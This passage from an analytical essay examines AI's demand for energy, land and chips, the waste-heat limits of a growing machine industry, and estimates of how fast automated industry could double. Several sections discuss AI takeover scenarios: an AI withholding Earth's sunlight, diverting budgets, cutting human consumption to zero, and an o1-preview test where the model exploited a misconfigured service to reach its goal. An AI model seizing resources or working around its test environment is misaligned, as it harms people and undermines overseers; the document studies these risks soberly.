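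Smith disputes the claim that computing will become too cheap. He argues that more AI makes society richer, so people spend more on its most valuable uses and it remains too expensive for the least valuable ones. This would be convincing if the supply of AI could not catch up with that spending. But if companies can keep building more at $5 a unit, competition will keep bringing the rental price back towards $5.

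The dispute therefore depends on what limits the supply of AI. Smith's argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and he suggests computing power. He cites Rock's Law, which says the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that energy is not the only limit on chip production. The limited supply of lithography machines supports his argument in the short run, because it restricts how quickly anyone can add advanced processors. That limit would weaken if AI systems learned to make these machines quickly.

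Energy is different because people need it too. Smith accepts that if companies could turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up energy prices until people could not afford fuel or food. He compares this to the decline of horses. They never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land and human labor needed to keep them became worth more in other uses. He also mentions the Colorado River, where farming companies use most of the water and households sometimes run short.

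*Four scenarios of job reducing AI* applies the same idea to workers. A farmer without land, a tractor or seeds produces very little. If AI systems can earn more from these things than the farmer can, the owners of these things will rent them to AI systems, and the farmer's skills will be worth much less.

Smith republished the essay in 2026 with a new preface, in which he says AI's main economic danger is that it could take too much land and energy. He favours some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that US senator Bernie Sanders proposed. This brings him closer to Barnett, since both now expect the outcome to depend on whether AI can take resources that people need.

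Such a limit would create the condition that Smith's argument requires. In the energy example, a law could restrict machine operators to 40 units and reserve 60 for people. The operators might pay 6 for each of their units, while people continued to pay 1. The economy would lose whatever the operators could have produced with the 40 extra units they would otherwise have bought. If AI had become very productive, a tax on its energy use might give people more, provided the government passed the money on to them.

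### What the data-centre boom can test

The data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026 can test whether heavy demand from machine operators raises prices and leaves other buyers with less. It does not test the scenario in which AI systems expand for their own purposes, because people ordered these data centres and are paying for them.

There is no sign of a general shortage of silicon wafers, but makers of memory and processors are competing for a limited number of lithography machines. A memory maker that uses more of its capacity for AI processors has less left for laptops and phones, so a buyer who never uses AI could pay more for a laptop.

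Other causes can raise prices more than AI does. Data centres account for less than a third of the growth in copper demand that S&P Global projects, so AI would not explain the whole of a rise in copper prices. In talks in 2018, Korinek listed rising pay for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley as developments consistent with machines absorbing more resources, but both could also rise because people were buying more software.

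A large new customer can even lower other people's electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs, and sells a million megawatt-hours that each cost $50 to generate. It has to charge $150 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs. A data centre then doubles the utility's sales. If the existing lines and power plants can meet the extra demand, the utility spreads its fixed costs over twice as many megawatt-hours, and the price falls to $100. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year saves $500.

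If the data centre needs new lines and plants that cost another $200 million a year, and everyone shares that cost, the price rises to $200 and the household pays $500 more than it did at first. The two effects cancel out if the new equipment costs $100 million a year. Regulators can protect households by making the data centre pay for the equipment it needs, although its demand for fuel could still raise the cost of generation.

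The effect on bills may also change over time. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the first years of a robot-building boom, as investors outbid other buyers, and to fall once the new factories are producing.

Machine demand can crowd people out without raising prices, because utilities don't always sell grid connections to the highest bidder. Suppose a substation has 100 megawatts to spare and the utility serves applicants in order. A data centre applies first and takes 90 megawatts. A housing developer who needs 20 megawatts then has to wait for the utility to build more capacity, even if electricity prices have not changed and the developer would have paid more for the connection.

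## 2024 to 2026: land, sunlight and heat in a much larger machine economy

A data centre can delay a housing estate, but its effects are mostly local. An industry hundreds of times larger than today's would compete with crops for sunlight and warm the planet. It could make Earth hard to live on even if the AI systems running it had no hostility towards people.

Optimists reply that an AI system with that much industry could leave Earth alone and lose very little. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI built a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collected by that fraction, or about a seventieth of a second's worth each year.

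### The price of a gap in the collectors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered this argument in 2024. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he compares expecting an AI to leave Earth its sunlight with asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, but he still has no reason to hand it over. An AI that can use every extra watt loses a little by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight, so it will leave one only if it wants something that the gap provides.

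An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave Earth its sunlight, because it would only need to value doing so at a billionth of what it values the Sun's whole output. Yudkowsky accepts this. He calculates that keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, and agrees that an AI could supply this if it wanted to. Farms would need far more sunlight, because crops store only a small part of it as food, but this would still be a tiny share of the Sun's output. One commenter on the LessWrong post, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, agreed with its claim as it applies to AI systems that don't care about people. The disagreement is about whether they would care, and the size of the Solar System is no evidence about that.

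An AI that cared slightly about humans might value something other than the lives people want, such as human genes or art. It could store samples of these and still cover the fields.

Trade would give people only limited protection. Yudkowsky imagines trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him a cookie. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy one for less elsewhere. People would likewise have to offer an AI something worth more to it than whatever it could make with Earth's sunlight. They could do this most easily while AI systems still depend on human industry, but they would need a way to enforce any promises the AI systems made then.

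An AI might also spare Earth because it was unsure of the consequences of destroying it. It might want to study living ecosystems later, or fear punishment from someone it had not yet met. If destroying Earth had even a one in 20 million chance of making the AI lose 1% of everything it would otherwise gain, it would do better to leave the gap in its collectors. But people left alive might build a rival AI or sabotage the collectors, and an equally small chance of that would cancel the benefit. The AI's uncertainty could therefore favour either choice.

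All of this assumes that some AI would want all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to push AIs in that direction, because a company whose AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program on another machine. The program failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a misconfigured control service and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret text it was looking for. The test shows that a model trained on hard problems can be very persistent at a task. But the model was still doing what the testers had asked, so the result is little evidence that it would seek a power plant.

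### Six doublings to 1% of sunlight

An industry confined to Earth would reach limits long before it could surround the Sun. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight (a terawatt is a trillion watts) and radiates the same amount back into space. People use about 20 terawatts, based on the IEA's yearly total cited in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Almost all the energy people use becomes heat, whether it powers a furnace or a GPU.

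If industry added heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it would add about 1,220 terawatts, which is 61 times the rate at which people use energy now. Energy use would have to double about six times to reach that level. That would take nearly two centuries at the average growth rate from 1964 to 2024, about 2.1% a year, or about six years if energy use doubled every year.

A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If f is the added heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, then

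new temperature = old temperature × (1 + f)^(1/4)

Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin, or about −18°C, which is its effective temperature. If f is 0.01, the effective temperature would rise by about 0.6 degrees, and the average surface temperature, which is about 15°C, would rise by about 0.7 degrees. The actual warming would probably be greater because these figures leave out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

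Spread over the planet's surface, 1,220 terawatts is 2.4 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. At 1% of sunlight, waste heat would therefore be nearly as strong as the greenhouse effect people have already caused, and would add to it. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) puts the level at which direct heating becomes important to the climate at about 10,000 terawatts, but the comparison with greenhouse gases suggests that it would matter well below that level.

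In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, added heat alone would warm the planet by about 6 degrees after about nine doublings of today's energy use, 12 degrees after about ten, and 42 degrees after about twelve. They cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 degrees might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, and research suggesting that 12 degrees could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 degrees of warming, the planet could start to lose its water.

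Nachtrieb and Smith continue the calculation until the surface reaches the boiling point of water, which they find would take 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, their figure for the recent growth of AI's electricity demand. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable before then. The calculation also applies AI's growth rate to all the energy people use, although AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's own consumption would add at least 28 years.

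People cannot count on physics to stop an expansion before it harms them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about very fast growth, concludes that fundamental physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed for a calculation, are very unlikely to block such growth this century. An industry could grow sixtyfold and still add only 1% to the heat Earth receives from the Sun.

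### Why panels and reactors heat the planet differently

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds heat to the planet. Solar panels use sunlight that was already reaching Earth, so they add heat mainly by absorbing light that the ground beneath them would have reflected back into space.

Suppose 100 units of sunlight reach a patch of desert that reflects 30 and absorbs 70. A solar panel placed there reflects 10 and absorbs 90. It turns 20 of those into electricity, which a data centre soon turns back into heat. The planet now absorbs 90 units instead of 70, so supplying 20 units of electricity has added 20 units of heat. On darker ground that already reflected only 10 units, the same panel would add none. A nuclear plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would add 60 units of heat to supply the same 20 units of electricity,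 wherever it stood.

Better panels add less heat for the electricity they supply. If the desert panel were 40% efficient, it would supply 40 units of electricity and still add only 20 units of heat. Balbi and Lingam calculate that ideal panels, which reflect and waste nothing, would add about 30% as much heat as nuclear energy for the same power, and they treat this as a lower bound.

Fossil fuels would cause problems much sooner, because they add greenhouse gases as well as heat. Binder argues that their effect on the climate would limit their use before coal and gas ran short, but an AI system indifferent to the climate would not have that reason to stop burning them. Binder's series *The AI industrial explosion* finds that, with current technology, an automated economy could grow more than twice as fast on its existing mix of fuels as on solar power alone.

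People or machines could cancel some of the warming by reflecting more sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Offsetting 1,220 terawatts would require reflecting about 0.7% more of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This would leave slightly less light for crops and solar panels, and someone would have to keep replacing the particles for as long as the industry ran.

### Solar panels or fields

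An industry that used solar power to avoid adding heat would need a great deal of land. *The AI industrial explosion* considers thin, short-lived panels that robots could make quickly, and estimates that covering all the world's land with them would supply about 6,000 terawatts. The physicist Tom Murphy got a similar result on his blog Do the Math (2011). He started with energy use of 12 terawatts and assumed it would grow tenfold each century. After 275 years, energy use would be about 6,700 terawatts, and panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover all the land to supply it. Murphy points out that this would leave nowhere to grow food.

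Farming occupies about a third of the world's land, and crops alone about a tenth. The table uses Binder's estimate to show how much land solar power would take as energy use doubled. It also shows how much the surface would warm, before feedbacks, if all the energy came from nuclear plants instead.

| Doublings from today | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of all land, if solar | Surface warming, if nuclear |
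|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.3% | 0.01°C |
| 4 | 320 | 5% | 0.2°C |
| 5 | 640 | 11% | 0.4°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 21% | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 85% | 3°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | More than all of it | 11°C |

After five doublings, the panels would cover about as much land as all the world's crops, and after six, slightly more than the area of Africa. The first four doublings would leave room for farming, since the Sahara alone could supply about 370 terawatts at the average output Binder assumes. Panels could also go on the sea, at extra cost.

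Whether an expansion would spare farmland depends partly on the resources needed to carry electricity. Binder estimates that a complete solar grid with storage could generate as much energy as it took to make in about 4 days if the panels stood beside the factories. At 3,000 kilometres, this would take 28 days because the power lines need so much metal. Fast expansion would therefore favour panels near the factories. Both could go in the desert, but existing factories, ports and workers are mostly elsewhere, often close to good farmland.

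Binder prefers solar to nuclear power for a fast expansion because large nuclear plants take a long time to build. If that is right, competition for land could become a serious problem before heat from nuclear power did. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoid robots if they used 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet. That much sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts, two thirds more than Binder's panels could supply if they covered all the land on Earth.

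### Waste rock and cooling water

Mining for so many panels would leave a lot of waste. Binder estimates that a 1,000-terawatt solar power system would contain 884 million tonnes of copper, about 90% of the copper that miners could now extract at a profit. Each tonne requires processing roughly 200 tonnes of rock, or about 177 billion tonnes in all. The panels and other equipment would be designed to last only a year, because a fast-growing industry would soon replace them. The industry would therefore also produce enormous quantities of scrap unless it recycled nearly everything.

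Water shortages would depend heavily on location. A leading-edge fab needs up to 10 million gallons a day, so a thousand of them would use up to about 14 cubic kilometres a year. That is well under 1% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water people withdraw each year, but a few fabs could exhaust a small river. Cooling is a larger problem. Removing 1,220 terawatts of heat by evaporation would take about 16,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, four times what people withdraw, so an industry of that size would have to use air or seawater for most of its cooling.

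In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that self-sufficient AI would probably have to adapt to the heat and pollution from its own industry. But machines could tolerate many conditions that people cannot, so production could continue after the environment became dangerous for people, as in Critch's story.

### Moving industry into space

Carl Shulman thinks waste heat is the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around, and that it would eventually force industry to move off the planet. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he estimates that the rest of the Solar System has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. There is little reason to keep chips on Earth, since AI researchers could run on computers in orbit and send back only their results, such as the design of a new drug. Nachtrieb and Smith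 also conclude that continued growth would require collecting sunlight in space, although Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company with an interest in that conclusion.

The computers would have to move to space along with the solar panels. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) identifies no obvious limit on how much power satellites could beam to the ground. But that power would turn into heat on Earth, just as nuclear power does, so beaming it down would solve the land shortage but not the heat problem.

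The difficulty is timing, because Earth already has mines, fabs, ports and repair crews, so the first several doublings would almost certainly be cheaper here. Suppose an industry used 1,220 terawatts on Earth and 1 terawatt in space, and each part could double in a year. The part in space would need about ten years to reach 1,220 terawatts. If the part on Earth kept doubling for only the first three of those years, it would use almost 9,800 terawatts, which would warm the surface by nearly 6 degrees if the power were nuclear.

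Starting with a small factory would take even longer. Even if it could make all its own parts, the 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA's team designed in 1980 would need 23 doublings to reach a billion tonnes, about half the weight of the steel the world makes in a year. A 100,000-tonne factory would need ten fewer doublings, but someone would first have to build and launch it.

Sparing Earth would therefore require industry to forgo a much larger share of its energy at the start than the 4.5 parts in 10 billion that optimists quote. That figure assumes a whole Dyson swarm, for which losing Earth's sunlight would make almost no difference. An industry that still depended on Earth for nearly all its energy would have to give up much of its growth to leave people their farmland and a tolerable climate.

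A patient AI without rivals could still wait without losing much. The Sun should keep shining for about 5 billion years, so a ten-year pause would forgo only about 2 parts in a billion of its remaining output. Even very slight concern for people could justify both the pause and the gap in the collectors. An AI would lose far more by waiting if it expected people to switch it off soon or if it had competitors. A rival that doubled in size every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that very fast AI progress could bring.

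Countries would face similar pressure even if people owned all the machines and wanted to protect the climate. Shulman expects some governments to welcome factories that others refuse, because the income would be so large. A country that hosted a one-terawatt nuclear-powered industry would collect the income and taxes, while the heat would warm the planet by about a two-thousandth of a degree. No single project of that size would seem worth stopping. A limit on total heat would work only if the most permissive countries also accepted it.

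## 2025 to 2026: how fast an automated industry could grow

The faster industry grows, the sooner it could take over farmland or overheat the planet. An industrial explosion is the very fast growth that follows once machines can build more machines without human labour.

Two detailed estimates suggest that a fully automated industry could at first take about a year to double in size. Both assume that AI can already do the mental work people do, and neither predicts when it will be able to.

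### Three stages, and a robot that pays for itself

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote the earlier estimate for Forethought as a rough research note. They divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps watching through phone cameras and telling them what to do next. Better instruction might double the output of the average worker, better planning might triple the output of the average firm, and office workers who moved into manual jobs might double the workforce. Multiplied together, these gains give a twelvefold increase in output, which they round to about ten.

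The threefold gain from planning looks optimistic. The estimate comes from comparing average firms with the best ones. But *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder's technical series, attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between factories to things AI could supply, such as good management. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Still, an AI system could begin an expansion nobody requested at this stage, before capable robots exist, by hiring people to build for it.

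In the second stage, robots replace the workers and make more robots. A group of factories can make the new robots together, so no single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Small objects generally take less time to build, so these machines could multiply faster.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of robot factories by comparing the value factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note misprints both figures as billions). If manufacturers had made only new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this two to four times faster, which would bring the doubling time to a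 year or less.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for a copy of itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive each hour would earn $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for a copy in five months.

But that price only covers the use of a factory that someone has already built. An owner might normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but an industry that doubles every two years has to recover it in two. This makes the factory's share of the robot's cost five times higher. Even if factory costs made up the entire $100,000, the robot would then cost $500,000, and it would earn almost that much, $480,000, in two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because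 AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

The two methods agree partly because each includes large adjustments based on judgement. The final estimate in the main text is a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Faster with practice, up to a limit

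Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots became half as expensive to build, a given industry could build them twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole and between one and ten for the chemical industry. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

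If the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The total time approaches six years as the doublings continue, so the formula gives an infinite number of robots at six years. In reality, the acceleration would have to stop before then.

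Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit on how fast robots could multiply. They suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and about 30 more doublings would bring the number to 100 trillion. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, it would fall from a year to about nine hours before robots ran out of energy.

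The comparison with animals shows that complex things can reproduce quickly, but rats find their food ready-made, while an automated industry would have to build its own inputs, including lithography machines. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if another kind of factory or machine improved more slowly than robots, it could slow the growth of the whole industry.

### Growth from a table of purchases

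Binder starts from the 2017 US input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that aluminium smelters use. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the tables with records of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. He assumes that robots and AI replace all the workers but production methods stay the same.

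He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries can grow together, which is von Neumann's greatest growth rate. If x is the list of each industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate, then

(I − A)x = gBx

A contains what each industry uses up for every dollar of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment. B contains the buildings and equipment each industry needs for every dollar of yearly output. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is the amount of each good left over after current production, and the right side is the amount the industries need in order to expand. For steel, the amount left after making goods and repairing old plants has to equal the amount that goes into new plants and machines.

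With a single good, A and B are ordinary numbers. Suppose machines make machines. Each produces one machine's worth of output a year, and a fifth of this goes on materials and repairs. A is then 0.2 and B is 1, so g is 0.8: each unit of capital yields a net 0.8 units a year. If new machines start work immediately, their number doubles in

ln 2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.87 years

or 10.4 months. If the owners reinvest only half of the net output, g falls to 0.4 and doubling takes 20.8 months.

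The full calculation in *The AI industrial explosion* gives similar results. These figures assume that factories run around the clock except for maintenance, as they might in wartime. Each row adds another cost to the row above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
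| Higher mining and energy costs | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output for consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The result also holds outside the United States. Less detailed tables for 16 wealthy countries, including the United States, give an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour and existing working hours.

Construction and machinery make up more than a third of output in the fastest-growing economy, while robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Binder writes in his essay that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In his technical series, however, the same increase lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast, but the cost of robots and chips matters more than the essay suggests.

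### How much is left for people

Whoever decides how much to reinvest also decides how much people receive. The table continues the one-good example, starting from a net output of 100 a year. It assumes that people receive everything the owners don't reinvest.

| Share reinvested | Doubling time | People receive at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 months | 80 | 178 | 396 |
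| 50% | 21 months | 50 | 369 | 2,730 |
| 80% | 13 months | 20 | 491 | 12,036 |
| 100% | 10 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People who could live on 20 a year at first would end up far richer than those who began with 80, but only if the owners kept paying out a fifth of the output. If the owners reinvested everything forever, people would receive nothing, even though the economy would have grown about 3,000-fold in ten years.

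Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. In the example, after two years an economy that reinvests everything is about twice as large as one that reinvests half, and after ten years it is 55 times as large. People in the smaller economy would be very rich by today's standards, but the larger one could outbid them for copper and energy.

### The first few years

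An industrial explosion would begin slowly because today's economy makes too little of the equipment needed for rapid growth. Machinery is about 1% of US output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Robots are scarce, and so are machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Binder expects these shortages to raise prices, which would bring idle factories back into use. More people might also work in factories during the boom.

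The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* estimates how quickly each industry could expand without reducing what people consume today. Machinery and metals output could double within months, since both start from a low level. Electricity would take much longer, because it is already a large industry and new power plants require a lot of equipment. Allowing for construction delays, electricity output would double in about four years and again in roughly two more. The number of robots could grow from near zero to tens of millions in those first four years.

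Even a small automated sector could eventually overtake the rest of the economy. In a simpler calculation, the sector receives a fixed share of US economic output each year and reinvests everything it makes. It matches the rest of the economy in about five years if that share is 13%, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. The smaller share is roughly $30 billion a year, about the price of one leading-edge chip factory.

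An AI system that controlled a large company's budget could perhaps divert that much. However, the calculation assumes that the automated sector can make everything it needs from the start, however small it is. $30 billion would not buy both a fab and the mines, power plants and machine makers that supply it. As with NASA's lunar factory, growth would then depend on how quickly outside suppliers could deliver the missing parts.

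### Old methods and missing tasks

Keeping production methods fixed probably makes Binder's main estimate too slow. A factory without people doesn't need offices or a payroll department. *The AI industrial explosion* also finds that older methods would support faster growth, because they used more workers and less machinery. A steel mill built like one from 1947 might need fifty workers instead of five, but if robots were cheap, the savings on machinery would be worth more than the extra labor. Combining such changes reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months.

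Better technology might shorten the doubling time further. The fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that solar power systems designed to last only a year could double in ten days to a month. That estimate covers only energy, and the series accepts that robots and silicon chips, which have longer supply chains, could slow growth in the rest of the economy.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that this would delay growth rather than permanently limit it. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. If production doubled every year, there would be just over four years to automate the last task.

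This works if most people can learn the task. If the task were diagnosing faults in a lithography machine, and only a few thousand people knew how, millions of former drivers and shop assistants could not quickly join them. Growth would then reach its limit when those few thousand were fully occupied, possibly before the first doubling.

### Ore, permits and waiting

Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. The technical series checks this metal by metal. As the economy grew, copper miners would have to use poorer ore. The ore is about 0.5% copper today and would be 0.25% in an economy five times larger, which would double the equipment needed for each tonne of copper. In an economy ten times larger, the ore would be close to 0.1% copper. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that extraction below that grade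 could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful.

Time is a more serious difficulty than cost. In the one-good example, suppose that output takes L years to become working capacity. The growth rate then has to satisfy

g = 0.8 × e^(−gL)

| Delay before new capacity works | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
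| 6 months | 14 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 4 years | 31 months |
| 17 years | 6 years |

Short delays have a limited effect on the growth rate, but long ones determine it almost by themselves. The last row uses the average time from discovering a copper deposit to producing metal. Most equipment takes much less time, so the row does not describe a whole economy. But if the economy doubled every year, a copper deposit discovered today would start production when the economy was 131,000 times larger. Yearly doubling therefore requires mines to open much sooner, even if they produce only a small share of output.

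The faster cases in *The AI industrial explosion* assume that permits take no time and that robot crews match the fastest construction on record. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so the construction assumption is not absurd. The permit assumption requires governments to cooperate or someone to evade them. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder describes roughly yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation.

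Like Shulman, Binder expects some countries to welcome factories that others refuse. This is a good reason to doubt that a national ban would stop an industrial explosion. The argument is weaker for mining, since a copper company can only mine where there is copper.

### Chips inside a large category

Making chips could be the hardest part to speed up. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* accepts that AI might do a fab's engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster and quickly train technicians to repair the machines. Without humanoid robots, though, chipmakers would still have to wait 12 to 18 months for EUV lithography machines. If ASML kept increasing its capacity by 30% a year, it would have 3.7 times as much after five years, while an economy that doubled every year would be 32 times larger.

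A reader raised this objection in the comments on *The AI industrial explosion*. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so builders could make up for slow construction by starting more fabs. He also acknowledged that one of his broader categories might hide a shortage. Another reader suggested that makers of less advanced chips could expand much faster. The input-output tables can't settle this, because a fab can sit idle for lack of one EUV machine, however little the machine contributes to total output.

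Recent spending supports the objection. *Silicon ceiling*, a reposted press article and so a weak source, reports that five large cloud companies have tripled their combined capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion a year. The roughly 50 largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools and other data-centre hardware increased theirs by only half. The article quotes the head of TSMC as saying that there are "no shortcuts" and that a new fab takes two to three years. Suppliers may be holding back because they doubt the demand will last, but that doubt would be less of an obstacle for an AI system that could pay in advance.

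How much this matters also depends on how many chips each automated worker needs. Binder's series uses a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that a server with eight GPUs could replace about 130 workers. Plausible estimates of that computing power span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times more than the central estimate, a server would replace little more than one worker, and an automated economy would need far more fabs.

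### Why many economists expect much less

Most published forecasts are far lower. *The curve* (2025) lists estimates of 0.06% a year by the economist Daron Acemoglu and 1% a year by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and points out that both effectively assume AI will not improve. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes a forecast in which output nearly doubles after 20 years. That forecast assumes AI makes mental work 30% more productive and so helps researchers innovate faster.

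These forecasts describe AI that assists workers, so they don't contradict an estimate of what would happen if machines replaced all workers. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh do consider full automation. *The curve* reports that their forecast has US output tripling over 15 years, which means doubling about every nine and a half years. In their baseline, full automation takes up to 20 years, whereas Binder's calculation begins once AI can do all the work.

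Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. In a passage quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, the economist Ben Jones points out that farming has fallen from about half of economic output to a couple of per cent because machines made food cheap. Automated factories could likewise produce vast amounts of goods without adding much to gross domestic product (GDP), the total market value of what an economy makes. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell argues more generally that real GDP does not measure a quantity of anything.

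Binder counts physical output instead. Jones could therefore be right about GDP even if the number of machines, and the land and electricity they use, doubled every year. Farmers competing with solar companies for land would notice this physical growth even if official statistics barely recorded it.

Other critics expect large changes but not explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts much faster scientific progress, but economic growth orders of magnitude below the most dramatic forecasts.

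None of the calculations assigns a probability to an industrial explosion. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder shows an explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because his yearly doubling depends on AI that can do all the necessary work, machines that can carry it out and governments that allow it, and the input-output tables provide no evidence about any of these. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, however, gives about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century, and warns against high confidence.

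### If AI systems decide what to build

Both estimates mostly assume that people own the machines. But Davidson and Hadshar note that many of the ways AI systems could overthrow humanity depend on controlling new factories and equipment, so faster industrial growth could make a takeover possible sooner. Binder worries more about human rulers, who could ignore their citizens as some oil-rich governments do.

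If AI systems decided what to reinvest, the greatest possible growth rate would stay the same, because it depends only on the production methods. The amount left for people could change completely. With c as the list of goods that people consume, the equation becomes

(I − A)x = gBx + c

Human owners have an obvious reason to keep c above zero. An AI system whose only goal was more chips would supply people with goods only while it needed their work or their resistance could threaten it. If it then cut c to zero, an economy that had been reinvesting half its output would grow twice as fast.

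In his series, Binder finds that converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses would save a few months at most, partly because his model does not allow living standards to fall. An AI system indifferent to people might reach the first doubling sooner by taking over power plants and factories that now supply households.

Human demand would also no longer limit growth, since machines could be the customers, as in Korinek's model. One commenter on *The AI industrial explosion* thought demand would still limit growth if humans stayed in control, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that humans in control might also expand without limit, for example in an arms race.

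Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in about three and a half years. People who wanted only a comfortable life could then stop expanding the economy, but AI systems that wanted more chips would have no reason to stop there.

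## 2026: how far AI is from running its own supply chain

An AI system trying to acquire ever more chips would still have to get them from people, who do much of the work at every step from the mine to the data centre. This dependence may protect people, since an AI that harmed them could lose its supply of chips and electricity. That protection could end once machines can do the work alone.

### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

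A self-sufficient AI population could keep growing if every human died. According to Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), self-sufficiency depends on both the abilities of AI systems and the equipment they already run. An AI that knew how to run a power station might still fail if people had been running all the power stations, because the electricity could stop before the AI had built any robots.

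To keep growing, the AI systems would have to mine quartz, make chips and build data centres, and also repair and eventually replace everything they relied on, including their robots. Growth would exhaust one resource after another, so they would have to find new sources of electricity and discover new science and technology. They might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are caused by eruptions on the Sun and can damage power grids. An industry that did all this would have full closure, meaning that it made all its own parts and bought none from outside.

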